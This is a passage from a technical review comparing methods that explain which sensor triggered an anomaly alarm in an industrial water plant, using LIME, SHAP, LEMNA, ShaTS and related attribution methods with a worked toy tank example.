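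Conditional filling divides the tank's score very differently. Suppose the pumps can run at part speed and the normal records include every combination of readings that satisfies the balance. Any one or two of the alarm's values can then occur in normal operation, so every incomplete coalition scores 0, and the score reaches 9 only when the last signal joins. Each signal is last in a third of the orders, so its share is 3.

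An equal split doesn't help an operator, but it accurately reflects what the balance can show. If three readings contradict each other and nothing else is known, any of them could be false. Independent filling ranked inflow first only because it also used the tank's usual state. A second inflow sensor would help conditional filling, because it would contradict the false reading even when the pumps and the level are left out.

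Merrick and Taly object to conditional filling for another reason. In their example, a model recommends every man and ignores lifting ability, but all the good lifters in the records are men. Conditional filling gives 0.05 each to being male and to lifting ability, because knowing that someone lifts well also reveals that he is a man. Kernel SHAP correctly gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting ability. For a plant alarm, conditional filling could therefore blame a sensor that the detector ignores if its readings move with those of a sensor the detector uses.

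Takeishi and Kawahara consider it unrealistic to estimate the conditional distribution around an anomaly, which usually lies outside the normal data. They instead search near the alarm for the absent values that make the anomaly score as low as possible. In their tests with one altered feature, a faster approximation of this search beat Kernel SHAP with k-means centres in 22 of 24 combinations. The approximation needs the gradient of the score, so it is not strictly model-agnostic. In the tank example, the full search over a wide enough neighbourhood would again attribute 3 to each signal.

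### Explaining the largest errors

SHAP can also explain a single prediction instead of the whole anomaly score. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) does this in four steps for autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal data rebuilds abnormal records badly, and the size of the error serves as the anomaly score.

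1. Sort the features by reconstruction error and keep the largest, up to a chosen share of the total error. They settled on 80% by trial and error.
2. For each of these, run Kernel SHAP on the rebuilt value to find how much every other feature raised or lowered it.
3. Label a feature "contributing" if it pushed the rebuilt value away from the true one, and "offsetting" if it pushed it closer.
4. Show both groups in a table, with darker colours for larger values.

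In one example, a patient is prescribed a large amount of painkillers. The true amount is 1 after scaling, but the network rebuilds it as 0.01. The patient's age of 30, his clean medical history and a prescription five days earlier all pushed the rebuilt amount down, so they contributed to the anomaly. A recent car accident pushed it up and offset the anomaly.

The labels in step 3 can identify a contributing signal even when its SHAP value is negative, whereas a descending sort would rank that signal low. The tank's detector predicts the level change as *q* − 2*p*, which is +1 at the alarm, while the true value is −2. Compared with steady running on one pump, inflow raised the prediction by 3 and the pumps lowered it by 2, so inflow contributes and the pumps offset. If the false reading is 0 instead, inflow lowers the prediction by 2 while the true level change is 0. Antwarg and colleagues'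 rule still labels inflow as contributing, but a descending sort would put it last. Fung and colleagues use a descending sort without these labels.

Antwarg and colleagues also applied SHAP directly to the total error. In most cases the features with the highest SHAP values also had the highest reconstruction errors. The team took this as a reason to trust SHAP, but it could equally mean that, on their data, using SHAP this way added little to ranking the features by raw error.

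They tested the main method on artificial records in which one feature was the sum of two others. They altered one of the sums in 5,000 records and used hand-built autoencoders, so the correct explanation was known. The method missed a feature in only seven cases, and a larger background set fixed all seven. But the correct explanation consisted of the sum and both of its parts, so the test showed that SHAP could find the broken relationship, not that it could identify which of the three values had been changed. In the tank, the equivalent explanation would name the inflow, the level and the pumps.

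In a trial closer to practice, a car manufacturer's experts used the coloured tables to review 114 suspicious warranty claims. In over 85% of the claims, the first one to three features explained why the claim was unusual. Four experts said in interviews that the tables showed them where to start. These experts could judge for themselves whether a claim looked wrong, but a forged reading may look normal to a plant operator.

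## How does LEMNA work, and what does it change in LIME?

Like LIME, LEMNA (Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation) fits a surrogate model to altered copies of an input. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) introduced it for neural networks that detect malware and analyse program code. They argued that LIME explains such networks badly because one linear formula cannot follow a curved decision boundary, and because a separate coefficient for each feature ignores how the features depend on one another. LEMNA instead uses several linear formulas and ties the coefficients of neighbouring features together.

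### Several lines instead of one

LEMNA's surrogate is a mixture regression model:

*y* = Σ πₖ(βₖ*x* + εₖ)

The sum runs over *K* linear components. βₖ is the list of coefficients of component *k*, εₖ is its random error, and πₖ is its share of the mixture (unrelated to LIME's closeness weight π). Read literally, this formula cannot follow a curve, because a fixed weighted average of straight lines is another straight line. The version that Guo and colleagues fit is a probability distribution:

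*yᵢ* ~ Σ πₖ *N*(βₖ*xᵢ*, σₖ²)

In LEMNA, each altered copy *xᵢ* belongs to one of *K* bell curves, each centred on a different line, so copies from different parts of the neighbourhood can follow different lines.

The toy tank shows the benefit of fitting more than one line. With the level falling by 2 and two pumps running, its score is (2 − *q*)², where *q* is the inflow reading. Suppose the copies are spread evenly over readings from 0 to 5. The best single line has a slope of 1 and predicts a score of 4.8 at the alarm, where the true score is 9. If two lines each cover half the range, the upper one has a slope of 3.5 and predicts 8.0. (Each line has a constant term here, which the formula leaves out.) The true slope at the alarm is 6, so the upper line is closer but still not exact.

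The mixture therefore avoids LIME's preset kernel width, because the fit determines which copies count towards the line near the alarm. But the coefficients are still slopes. If all the copies lie very close to the tank's alarm, every component's coefficients approach LIME's values of −6, +6 and −12, so LEMNA ranks the signals as LIME does.

### The fused-lasso constraint

The second change limits how much the coefficients may vary from one input to the next:

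Σ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ *S*, for every component *k*

The sum runs over all inputs from the second to the last, in the order in which they appear in the data. The user sets *S*, the upper limit on this sum. A small *S* forces neighbouring inputs to have nearly equal coefficients, so they rise or fall in the ranking together. In a product review, Guo and colleagues want the explanation to pick out the whole phrase "not worth the price" instead of the single word "not".

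According to *Bayesian generalized fused lasso modeling via NEG distribution* (2016), Tibshirani and colleagues proposed the fused lasso in 2005 for inputs that are in some sense ordered. *Classification of arrayCGH data using a fused SVM* (2008) describes a second constraint in their version, which limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This pushes weak coefficients to zero. LEMNA omits this constraint, so its formula doesn't favour a short list of important inputs.

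### From the fitted mixture to a ranking

Guo and colleagues fit the mixture with expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between assigning the copies to components and refitting the components.

1. Make *N* copies of the input, each with a random subset of its features blanked out, and record the network's output for each copy.
2. Guess starting values for the shares πₖ, the coefficients βₖ and the variances σₖ².
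3. For each copy, compute how likely it is to belong to each component. This is πₖ*N*(*yᵢ* | βₖ*xᵢ*, σₖ²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all components. Assign the copies accordingly.
4. Update each component from its copies. Its share becomes its fraction of all copies, and its variance becomes their average squared error. Its coefficients come from a least-squares fit under the fused-lasso constraint.
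5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the components stop changing.
6. Choose the component that best approximates the network near the original input, and rank the features by its coefficients.

The other components do not affect the ranking. Guo and colleagues do not define "best" with a formula, but their diagram shows a line that passes through the input. Their formulas also do not weight copies by closeness to the input, so a copy with many blanked features counts as much as one with few.

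Blanking suits words and yes/no features, but zero is an ordinary reading for many sensors. In the tank's low-reading attack, the attacker reports an inflow of 0 while the level is steady and one pump runs. If blanking means setting a value to zero, it doesn't alter the inflow or the level change, because both are already 0. Only the pump's value can change, and blanking it lowers the score from 4 to 0. The samples therefore point to the pump and contain no information about the false inflow reading.

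The model also has many unknowns, *K*(2 + *M*) for *K* components and *M* inputs by Guo and colleagues' count. Their setting for program code, with 6 components and 200 inputs, requires estimating 1,212 unknowns from 500 copies. A tight fused-lasso constraint makes this feasible because it forces coefficients to be nearly equal, which leaves the fit little freedom. For a 2,550-number SWaT window, six components would have 15,312 unknowns.

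### The original experiments

Guo and colleagues first applied LEMNA to networks that find where functions begin in compiled programs. They compiled 2,200 programs at each of four optimisation levels and trained a recurrent network for each level to read sequences of up to 200 bytes. For the second task, they trained a feed-forward network on about 10,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, each described by 135 yes/no features. All five networks were at least 98.6% accurate.

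The fused-lasso budget *S* was 0.0001 for program code, so no two coefficients in a component could differ by more than that amount, and the bytes were ranked by even smaller differences. For PDF files, whose features have no meaningful order, *S* was 10,000. With outputs between 0 and 1, a budget that large effectively removes the constraint, so the PDF experiment tested only the mixture.

The first measure was how closely each surrogate reproduced the network's output. On program code, LIME's root mean square error was 0.15 to 0.18, against 0.01 to 0.02 for LEMNA. On PDF files it was 0.118 against 0.026. LEMNA would be expected to fit more closely because it uses six lines instead of one, but a closer fit does not guarantee that the coefficients of the chosen line rank the right features first.

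Three further tests checked the ranking itself by changing the top features and asking whether the network kept its original answer:

- **Deduction** blanks the top features, so a good explanation should make the network change its answer. Blanking the top 5 of 200 bytes left at most 25% of function-start answers unchanged.
- **Augmentation** copies the top features into an example of the opposite class. Copying five features into PDF files gave 75% of them the new label.
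- **Synthesis** keeps the top features and randomises the rest. With five features, 85% to 90% of the synthetic examples kept the original label.

LEMNA did much better than LIME in all three, and on PDF files LIME did no better than choosing features at random. Guo and colleagues also tried SHAP and reported in a footnote, without giving numbers, that it was very slow and did worse than LIME.

The explanations also made sense to programmers. In one case where the network correctly located a function start, LEMNA highlighted the padding bytes that compilers often insert just before a function. Guo and colleagues then used explanations of the networks' mistakes to create extra training examples. On code compiled at the second optimisation level, retraining reduced missed function starts from 48 to 23 and false ones from 33 to 29.

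### Later evaluations in security

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They reimplemented LEMNA from its description and compared it with LIME, SHAP and three methods that use a network's internal weights. The networks detected Android malware (two systems), malicious PDFs and vulnerable source code. The researchers removed the highest-ranked features step by step and measured how fast the network's confidence in its original answer fell. The average area under the resulting confidence curve was 0.58 for LIME, 0.70 for LEMNA and 0.82 for SHAP, where lower is better. LIME beat LEMNA on all four systems, including the PDF detector.

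The fused lasso cannot explain the PDF result, because Warnecke and colleagues also set *S* to 10,000 there. On source code, LEMNA gave high scores to a large share of the tokens, a different weakness that they do attribute to the fused lasso. For one malicious Android app, LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions as relevant, while a method that traces the output back through the network's layers marked 14. Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME when only a network's inputs and outputs are accessible.

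In August 2026, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues compared XSEC, their self-explaining classifier, with LEMNA and other baselines in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*. Their results for malicious PDFs disagree with the earlier ones on sparsity and repeatability, which both teams measured. Sparsity is higher when more scores lie near zero, and repeatability is the share of the top ten features that stays the same from run to run.

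| Malicious PDFs | LIME | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues | 0.752 | 0.727 |
| Sparsity, Shreekumar and colleagues | 0.785 | 0.970 |
| Repeatability, Warnecke and colleagues | 0.446 | 0.304 |
| Repeatability, Shreekumar and colleagues | 0.116 | 0.381 |

LEMNA gave the sparsest explanations of the ten methods on each of the three datasets where Shreekumar and colleagues could run it. They caution that methods sparser than XSEC were generally less faithful to the classifier, though they designed XSEC themselves. Both teams found LEMNA slower than LIME in every test.

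Differences between implementations may account for some of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues used six mixture components, and Warnecke and colleagues used three. The public code doesn't make clear which version is standard. Its description, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, calls the LEMNA folder a mixture regression in one place and a "Fused LASSO regression" in another. The repository also uses a separate model, a Dirichlet process mixture without fused lasso, to explain the PDF network. Fung and colleagues based their plant version on the 2018 paper and this public code. LIME led in Warnecke and colleagues' tests but not in Fung and colleagues' controlled plant test.

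### What counts as a neighbour in a plant

Unlike the bytes of a program, the columns of a sensor table have no fixed order. In the toy tank, LIME's coefficients are −6 for level change, +6 for inflow and −12 for pumps. In that order, neighbouring coefficients differ by 12 and 18, so the sum that the fused lasso limits is 30. If inflow comes first, followed by level change and pumps, the differences are 12 and 6, and the sum is only 18.

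With a budget between 18 and 30, LEMNA could keep LIME's coefficients under the second ordering but would have to change them under the first. The table shows the closest coefficients that each budget allows, assuming equal noise on every signal.

| Budget *S* | Column order | Inflow | Level change | Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | either | +6 | −6 | −12 |
| 18 | level, inflow, pumps | +2 | −4 | −10 |
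| 18 | inflow, level, pumps | +6 | −6 | −12 |
| 6 | level, inflow, pumps | −2 | −2 | −8 |
| 6 | inflow, level, pumps | 0 | −6 | −6 |

With a budget of 6 and level change as the first column, the false inflow sensor ties with the accurate level sensor. They tie for first place when the coefficients are sorted from highest to lowest, and for last place when they are sorted by absolute size. With inflow as the first column, the inflow sensor is alone in first place under the first sort and alone in last place under the second. The attack, the detector and the readings are identical in both cases, so the difference comes only from the column order.

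An input window adds time, which has a natural order. To apply LEMNA to SWaT's 50 seconds of 51 signals, someone first has to put the 2,550 numbers in one list. If the list starts with all 50 readings of the first signal, followed by all 50 of the second, and so on, 2,499 of the 2,549 neighbouring pairs are consecutive readings of the same signal. The constraint then makes sense, because a tank level one second ago and two seconds ago should matter about equally. It is less suitable when an attack starts partway through the window, since readings before and after the start may need very different coefficients.

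If the list instead holds all 51 signals for the first second, then all 51 for the next, neighbouring entries always belong to different signals, and the constraint pushes together the coefficients of whichever devices have adjacent columns. Sorting the columns by treatment stage would put only some related devices side by side, because a tank's level depends on its inlet valve, inflow, outflow and pumps, and a column has at most two neighbours.

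Guo and colleagues advise a larger *S* when features depend less on each other. Neither a large nor a small *S* suits plant signals well, because they depend strongly on each other but have no single order. HORSES, an alternative described in *Bayesian generalized fused lasso modeling via NEG distribution*, penalises the differences between all pairs of coefficients, so it needs no order. In the tank, those differences add up to 36 however the columns are arranged.

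Giving features similar coefficients also does not describe their combined effect. If a running pump is dangerous only while a valve is closed, a linear formula can include a pump term and a valve term, but it has no term for the two together. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) similarly argues that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are impractical for large water systems because they focus on individual features and miss interactions between sensors and actuators. It instead proposes a method based on factorization machines, models that include a term for each pair of inputs.

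## How are these methods fitted to a detector that watches many signals over time?

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA each explain one number and take a flat list of inputs. A SWaT detector reads 2,550 numbers (50 seconds of 51 signals) and predicts 51 more. To apply the methods, an analyst must choose one number to explain and combine the scores for the 2,550 readings into scores for the 51 signals. Either choice can change which device ranks first.

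### Which output to explain

Fung and colleagues apply LIME, SHAP and LEMNA to the detector's prediction for the signal with the largest error. The technique comes from Antwarg and colleagues, who explain several badly predicted signals instead of one. In the four-signal plant with squared errors of 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, the largest error is 79% of the total, so explaining that signal covers most of the alarm. If the plant's response to an attack has disturbed twenty signals, the largest error may be a small part of the total, and the explanation leaves out the rest.

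These methods can also explain the detector's total error. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) applies SHAP to the total error of an intrusion detector for computer networks. The base value was 0.025 and one attack record had an error of 0.73, so SHAP divided the difference of about 0.7 among the record's features.

*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) tests whether this improves on raw-error ranking. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a linear way of compressing data, which let Takeishi compute conditional filling exactly. In each of 957 trials on a table of car specifications, Takeishi replaced one of a car's 11 features with that feature's highest value in the test set. In one trial the altered feature was the car's weight, but the largest raw error was in engine size. Across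 all trials, Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than raw errors did.

Fung and colleagues say they use LIME, SHAP and LEMNA to explain a single prediction because the code for these methods assumes a single output. But the total error is also a single output, and they use it for saliency maps, which multiply each input by the gradient of the error. Their comparisons of SHAP or LEMNA with saliency maps therefore change both the method and the quantity being explained.

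A third candidate is the probability of an attack, which is already one number. It is available only if the detector is a classifier trained on labelled attacks.

### Why a prediction is not an error

An alarm goes off because the detector's prediction differs from the observed value. The observed value is not an input to the prediction, so an explanation of the prediction does not depend on the observed value.

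When the tank's alarm goes off, the predicted level change (*q* − 2*p*) is +1, but the level sensor reads −2. The table compares explanations of the prediction and of the squared error. The background for SHAP is steady operation with one pump running.

| Method and output | Inflow | Level change | Pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, prediction | +1 | no score | −2 |
| LIME, squared error | +6 | −6 | −12 |
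| SHAP, prediction | +3 | no score | −2 |
| SHAP, squared error | +9 | +6 | −6 |

Leaving out the level sensor helps here because its reading is accurate. But if the attacker leaves the inflow sensor alone and makes the level sensor report a rise of 3 during normal running, the detector still predicts 0, as it always does then. SHAP therefore gives inflow and pumps zero each and has no score for the level sensor. If SHAP explains the squared error instead, the level sensor correctly gets the whole score of 9.

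A real detector has a less limited input than this, because its window contains earlier readings of every signal. A false reading becomes an input one time step after the detector has compared it with a prediction. If the alarm comes at the first false reading, though, the window still contains only true readings, and the attack can affect the explanation only by influencing which signal is explained.

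Explaining the total error still requires a choice between treating the 51 observed values as fixed and treating them as extra inputs, which would bring the total to 2,601 inputs. Fung and colleagues' saliency maps score only the window. An autoencoder avoids this choice because it rebuilds its own input, so the observed values are already among the inputs.

### The argument of Idé and colleagues

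Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* that explaining the deviation *f*(*x*) − *y*, where *f*(*x*) is the prediction and *y* the observed value, gives the same result as explaining *f*(*x*) alone. Idé and Abe (2023) prove this in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*.

For LIME, the observed value *y* is the same constant in the output of every altered copy, so the regression absorbs it into the intercept, leaving the coefficients unchanged. For SHAP, the constant appears in both terms of every difference *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) and cancels. Both methods therefore give the same scores whether the observation is far off or exactly right. Idé and Abe call such methods "deviation-agnostic".

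Idé and colleagues demonstrate this on a hat-shaped function of two inputs. At one test point, LIME gave the first input a coefficient of −0.29 both when the observed output was 0.2, above the function's surface, and when it was 0, below the surface. SHAP did not distinguish the two cases either.

The proofs cover the deviation, but plant detectors use its square. The slope of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² is 2(*f*(*x*) − *y*) times the slope of *f*. In the tank the deviation is 3, so LIME's coefficients of +1 and −2 for the prediction become +6 and −12. With a single output, every coefficient for the prediction's inputs is multiplied by the same factor, so the deviation can reverse a signed ranking but cannot change a ranking by absolute size. With 51 outputs, the slope of the total error is the average of 51 such products, each with its own deviation, so the observations affect which signals come first.

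The argument therefore applies fully to the technique Fung and colleagues use for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. They consider the size of the deviations only when choosing which signal to explain. Antwarg and colleagues split the features into contributing and offsetting ones, which restores the direction of the deviation but not its size.

### Likelihood compensation

Idé and colleagues propose a different kind of score. Instead of measuring how much each input matters to the prediction, they look for the smallest correction to the inputs that would make the observation look normal. They call this likelihood compensation. The correction δ minimises

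[*y* − *f*(*x* + δ)]² / 2σ² + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|

The first term is the remaining error, measured against its usual variance σ². The other two terms keep the correction small, and the last also pushes most of the correction's entries to zero. Idé and colleagues include both penalties because the last one alone tends to pick one input at random from a correlated group.

The method needs neither the model's internals nor its training data:

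1. Estimate σ² from the model's errors on other test samples, giving more weight to similar ones.
2. Start with a correction close to zero.
3. Run the model on copies near the corrected input to estimate its slopes there.
4. Change the correction in the direction that reduces the error, and set very small entries to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error disappears or the slope becomes flat.

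In the tank, the prediction has to fall from +1 to −2. With only the sparsity penalty and a very small ν, the correction with the lowest penalty adds 1.5 pumps, because each pump changes the prediction by 2 and each unit of inflow changes it by only 1. The explanation would tell the operator that the readings would have been normal with 3.5 pumps running, which is no help.

Idé and colleagues recommend first dividing each input by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 0.5 for inflow and 0.2 for the pumps, correcting inflow takes 6 standard deviations and correcting the pumps takes 7.5. The method then changes only the inflow reading, from 5 to its true value of 2, so the score identifies the false sensor and recovers what it should have read. If the standard deviation for the pumps were 0.3, the method would go back to correcting the pumps.

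Likelihood compensation assumes that the observation is roughly correct. If the attacker falsifies the level sensor to show a rise of 3, the method looks for inputs that would explain that rise and raises the inflow reading from 2 to 5, although the inflow sensor is accurate. Idé and Abe accept this limit and say that no method could solve the problem if the error in *y* is far outside its expected range. In the tank example, SHAP does solve the problem when it explains the squared error, but it needs normal background data, which Idé and Abe assume is unavailable.

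The assumption suits the method's main application better than it suits a plant under attack. That application was explaining unusual electricity use in an Indian office building, where the meter reading was the output and the 12 inputs described the weather and the time. For Thursday 19 October, the method highlighted the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday. That day was a national holiday, which the model's inputs did not include. LIME's scores for the same month showed little beyond a weekly pattern. In a plant, each signal serves as the output in turn, including any that the attacker has falsified.

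### From 2,550 scores to 51

Once someone has chosen an output, the simplest way to get one score per signal is to score every reading and add up each signal's 50 scores. According to *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025), Fung and colleagues do this. Averaging gives the same ranking, because every signal has the same number of readings.

Shapley values are shares of a total, so the sum of one signal's values is still a share of that total. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so their sum shows how the output would change if all 50 of the signal's readings rose by the same amount. This hides signals that matter because they are changing. If the detector predicts a flow from the difference between the last two tank levels, the coefficients for those levels are +1 and −1, which add up to zero, and the level sensor drops out of the ranking. Adding absolute values avoids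 the cancellation, but it also adds up the random errors in 50 estimates.

The libraries' limit of ten features is a bigger problem here than in a table with one column per signal, because ten of the 2,550 readings can cover at most ten signals and could all come from one sensor.

Scoring readings separately can also produce physically impossible test inputs. For example, Kernel SHAP can keep a tank level sensor's false value at one second, replace it with a normal value at the next and use the false value again at the third. The detector then receives a tank level that jumps up and down every second.

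The alternative is to group the inputs first and treat each signal's whole history as a single player. A coalition either keeps all 50 readings of a signal or replaces them all with that signal's readings from a background window. LIME could also use this grouping, with one entry per signal in its simplified description, and fit 51 coefficients instead of 2,550.

Grouping each signal's readings before computing Shapley values gives the same result as summing the readings' values afterwards if the detector's output is a sum of the effects of single readings. Otherwise the two can differ widely. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last ten readings of a sensor and the last reading of a valve are all abnormal. If every reading is a player, each of the 11 gets 1/11, so the sensor's total is 10/11 and the valve's is 1/11. If the signals are the players, each gets 1/2. Both divisions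 satisfy Shapley's conditions, but the first gives the sensor more credit because it is relevant at more time steps, which matters little to an operator deciding which device to inspect.

### ShaTS

Franco de la Peña and colleagues designed ShaTS (Shapley values for Time Series models) to group readings before computing Shapley values. A group can contain all readings from one moment, one signal, or several related signals, such as those in one treatment stage. The last option also handles valves and pumps whose states occupy several yes/no columns, since these columns can form one group.

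For each group *G*, ShaTS estimates

φ_G = (1/*n*) Σⱼ average of [*v*(*T* ∪ *G*) − *v*(*T*)]

where *n* is the number of groups, *j* runs from 0 to *n* − 1, and the average is over randomly chosen coalitions *T* of *j* other groups. As in Kernel SHAP, the groups outside *T* take their readings from background data. Sampling each coalition size separately ensures that the estimate includes both small and large coalitions. The number of values to estimate doesn't grow with the length of the window, which also saves computing time.

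The team tested ShaTS on SWaT with a recurrent network that reads ten seconds of data and outputs the probability of an attack. They dropped seven signals that never changed. The remaining 44 took up 69 columns, which made 690 inputs over the ten seconds. The network detected 21 of the 28 attacks that had some data in the test set. For each detected attack, the team averaged every component's share of the explanation over the attack's windows and picked the component with the highest average.

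| Result on 21 detected attacks | ShaTS | Kernel SHAP, summed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked component ranked first | 14 | 6 |
| Attacked treatment stage ranked first | 19 | 8 |

Their attack-by-attack list gives 13 and 5 for the first row and matches the second. In eight of the attacks, the attackers manipulated more than one component, and any of those components counted as a correct answer.

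The methods also differ in how concentrated their scores are. During an attack on the chemical sensor AIT504, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the explanation. Kernel SHAP ranked another sensor first with 17.9%, followed by AIT504 with 17.8% and a third sensor with 17.7%.

A concentrated score can still be wrong. In an attack on a level sensor, a valve and the pump P-101, ShaTS gave 91.6% of the score to P-102, the backup pump that stayed off throughout SWaT's normal recording. In another attack that involved P-101 but not P-102, it gave P-102 88%. Kernel SHAP also ranked P-102 first both times, but with only about 12%.

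Grouping by moment showed which part of the window influenced the alarm most. Nine of the detected attacks started or ended in the test data. At the start of an attack, the latest readings in the window contributed most, and as the attack ended, the influence moved to the earliest ones. An operator could use this to estimate when the false readings began.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from grouping. ShaTS and Kernel SHAP also sample coalitions differently. ShaTS used 880 coalitions for each of its 44 values, while Kernel SHAP used 3,428 to estimate 690 values at once. Some of the scatter in Kernel SHAP's scores may be sampling error.

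The detector is a bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere. It learned from labelled attacks. The team cut the recording into 1,000-second segments and used the first 80% of each for training and validation and the rest for testing. Parts of one long attack could therefore be on both sides of the split, so the network may have learned the particular pattern of each attack it was tested on. Attack records also made up about 12% of the background data, so the explanations do not compare an attack with purely normal operation. The team did not test ShaTS on a detector trained only on normal data, which would have no attack patterns to draw on.

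## Which of their assumptions does an industrial process break?

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA all change signals independently, but in a plant the laws of physics and the control program tie the signals together, so the test inputs can contain signals that contradict each other. ShaTS treats each signal's whole history as one unit. This prevents test inputs in which a tank level jumps up and down every second, but not those in which two signals contradict each other.

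### Readings that cannot occur together

True readings in the toy tank always satisfy *d* = *q* − 2*p*, so a combination of readings is physically possible only if its score is 0. Only two of the eight coalitions that SHAP scores meet this condition: normal running and a tank that two pumps are draining. The coalition with the false inflow reading, the falling level and only one pump scores 25, nearly three times the alarm's score.

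The toy detector is a formula, so it gives a sensible score for any input. Normal records contain no such combination, so a neural network trained on them could output almost anything for it. Suppose a network matches the formula on every input except this one coalition, which it scores 0. The shares of inflow, level change and pumps change from 9, 6 and −6 to 4.8, 1.8 and 2.3. The false sensor still has the largest share, but the pumps move from last to second because of the score for a state the tank can never be in.

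*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticizes Shapley explanations in general because they can depend on how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. It also describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness. They built models that discriminated illegally on realistic records but behaved differently on the artificial records that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. Someone who tampered with a plant's detector could hide its reliance on a signal in the same way.

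Conditional filling avoids impossible inputs, but Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. It requires a model of how the signals depend on each other, and the shares then depend on which signals are in the list. In the tank, conditional filling gave each signal a share of 3. Adding a second level sensor that always agrees with the first changes the shares to 3.75 for inflow, 3.75 for the pumps and 0.75 for each level sensor, although the detector's output is the same.

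Kumar and colleagues treat this lowering of shares as a flaw. It can help find a false sensor, because two independent level sensors that agree are probably right. But a column that copied the first sensor's data would lower the shares just as much without adding any evidence that the reading is right.

### The case for using impossible inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the way Kernel SHAP fills in absent signals. They distinguish an object's true properties from the numbers given to an algorithm, and argue that only the numbers cause the output. To measure the effect of some of these numbers, they propose setting them and letting the rest vary as they usually do, even if the resulting combination of values could not occur in reality.

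Like Merrick and Taly, they object that conditional filling can give credit to a feature the model ignores, which Kernel SHAP's filling never does. They also compared the two on linear models, whose correct attributions are known, and Kernel SHAP's filling had smaller errors. However, a linear model responds to a change in an input the same way everywhere, so this test could not reveal harm from impossible inputs.

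An attack on the plant gives some extra support to the argument of Janzing and colleagues, because an attacker who falsifies a reading also sets one number and leaves the others alone. The state that triggers the alarm is then itself impossible. But Janzing and colleagues explicitly exclude cause and effect outside the computer, which is what the operator wants to know about.

### Replacing a signal with readings that fit

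*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces one signal at a time with readings from similar normal situations.

1. Take the 50-step input window that raised the alarm and leave the signal out.
2. Find the three normal windows whose other signals are most like those in the alarm.
3. Put the signal's readings from each of these windows into the alarm window and run the detector.
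4. Average the three falls in the anomaly score. This is the signal's attribution.

The search compares compressed versions of the windows, because distances between windows of 2,550 numbers are unreliable. One version of the method compresses each window to eight numbers with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of neural network. The other uses UMAP, which reduces each window to ten numbers and places similar windows near each other.

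The toy tank shows why this can work. Suppose the normal records contain three states: steady with one pump, steady with two pumps, and draining with two pumps. Using only the closest state for each signal gives these results:

| Signal replaced | Closest normal state, judged by the other signals | Value before → after | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | Draining, two pumps | 5 → 2 | 9 |
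| Level change | Steady, two pumps | −2 → 0 | 8 |
| Pumps | Steady, two pumps | 2 → 2 | 0 |

The false inflow sensor narrowly ranks first. The search for an inflow match ignores the inflow reading, so it automatically finds the draining tank, the background that gave SHAP its clearest explanation. Replacing either of the other signals leaves the false reading in the window, so the readings remain inconsistent.

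The method also avoids the problem that Janzing and colleagues found in conditional filling. If the detector ignores a signal, replacing that signal does not change the detector's output, so the signal's attribution is zero.

Mishra and colleagues tested the method on SWaT with five types of detector, all trained on normal data. They measured top-3 recall, the share of an attack's manipulated signals ranked in the top three, averaged over attacks.

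| Detector | Kernel SHAP | ShaTS | Conditional, VAE search | Conditional, UMAP search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.055 | 0.393 | 0.537 | 0.481 |
| Autoencoder | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| LSTM | 0.041 | 0.407 | 0.490 | 0.462 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.046 | 0.462 | 0.555 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.092 | 0.475 | 0.564 | 0.518 |

They did not test LIME or LEMNA. With the VAE detector and VAE search, the top three signals included all the manipulated signals in 17 of the 36 attacks, only some of them in five, and none in 14. Kim and colleagues describe four of those 14 (attacks 4, 13, 14 and 29) as leaving no trace in the recording. Excluding these four raises the average share of manipulated signals in the top three from 0.54 to 0.60.

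The results do not show how much of the gain comes from choosing similar normal windows, because the method also differs from ShaTS in replacing one signal at a time instead of whole coalitions. The only direct comparison between similar and randomly chosen normal windows is a pair of heatmaps, with no scores. Using the 50 closest windows instead of three raised recall slightly, from 0.537 to 0.550, so a very close match may not matter much.

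Mishra and colleagues prove that the attributions from the two choices differ by at most the detector's steepest response to the signal, multiplied by the distance between the two sets of replacement readings. This limit does not show which choice is better at finding the attacked signal.

Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers confirmed that it found the correct group of sensors in nearly every case they examined, but the researchers give no figures. One of the researchers works for Paul Wurth, the company that supplied the data.

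### Pumps and valves have no small changes

LIME assumes that the detector is nearly linear close to the alarm, and LEMNA makes the same assumption for each of its linear components. Both therefore need small changes to the input, but an input that records whether a pump is running can only switch between on and off.

In the toy tank, LIME gives the pumps a coefficient of −12 per pump, which is the average of two different effects and matches neither. Stopping one of the two pumps would raise the score from 9 to 25, a change of 16, while starting a third would lower it from 9 to 1, a change of 8.

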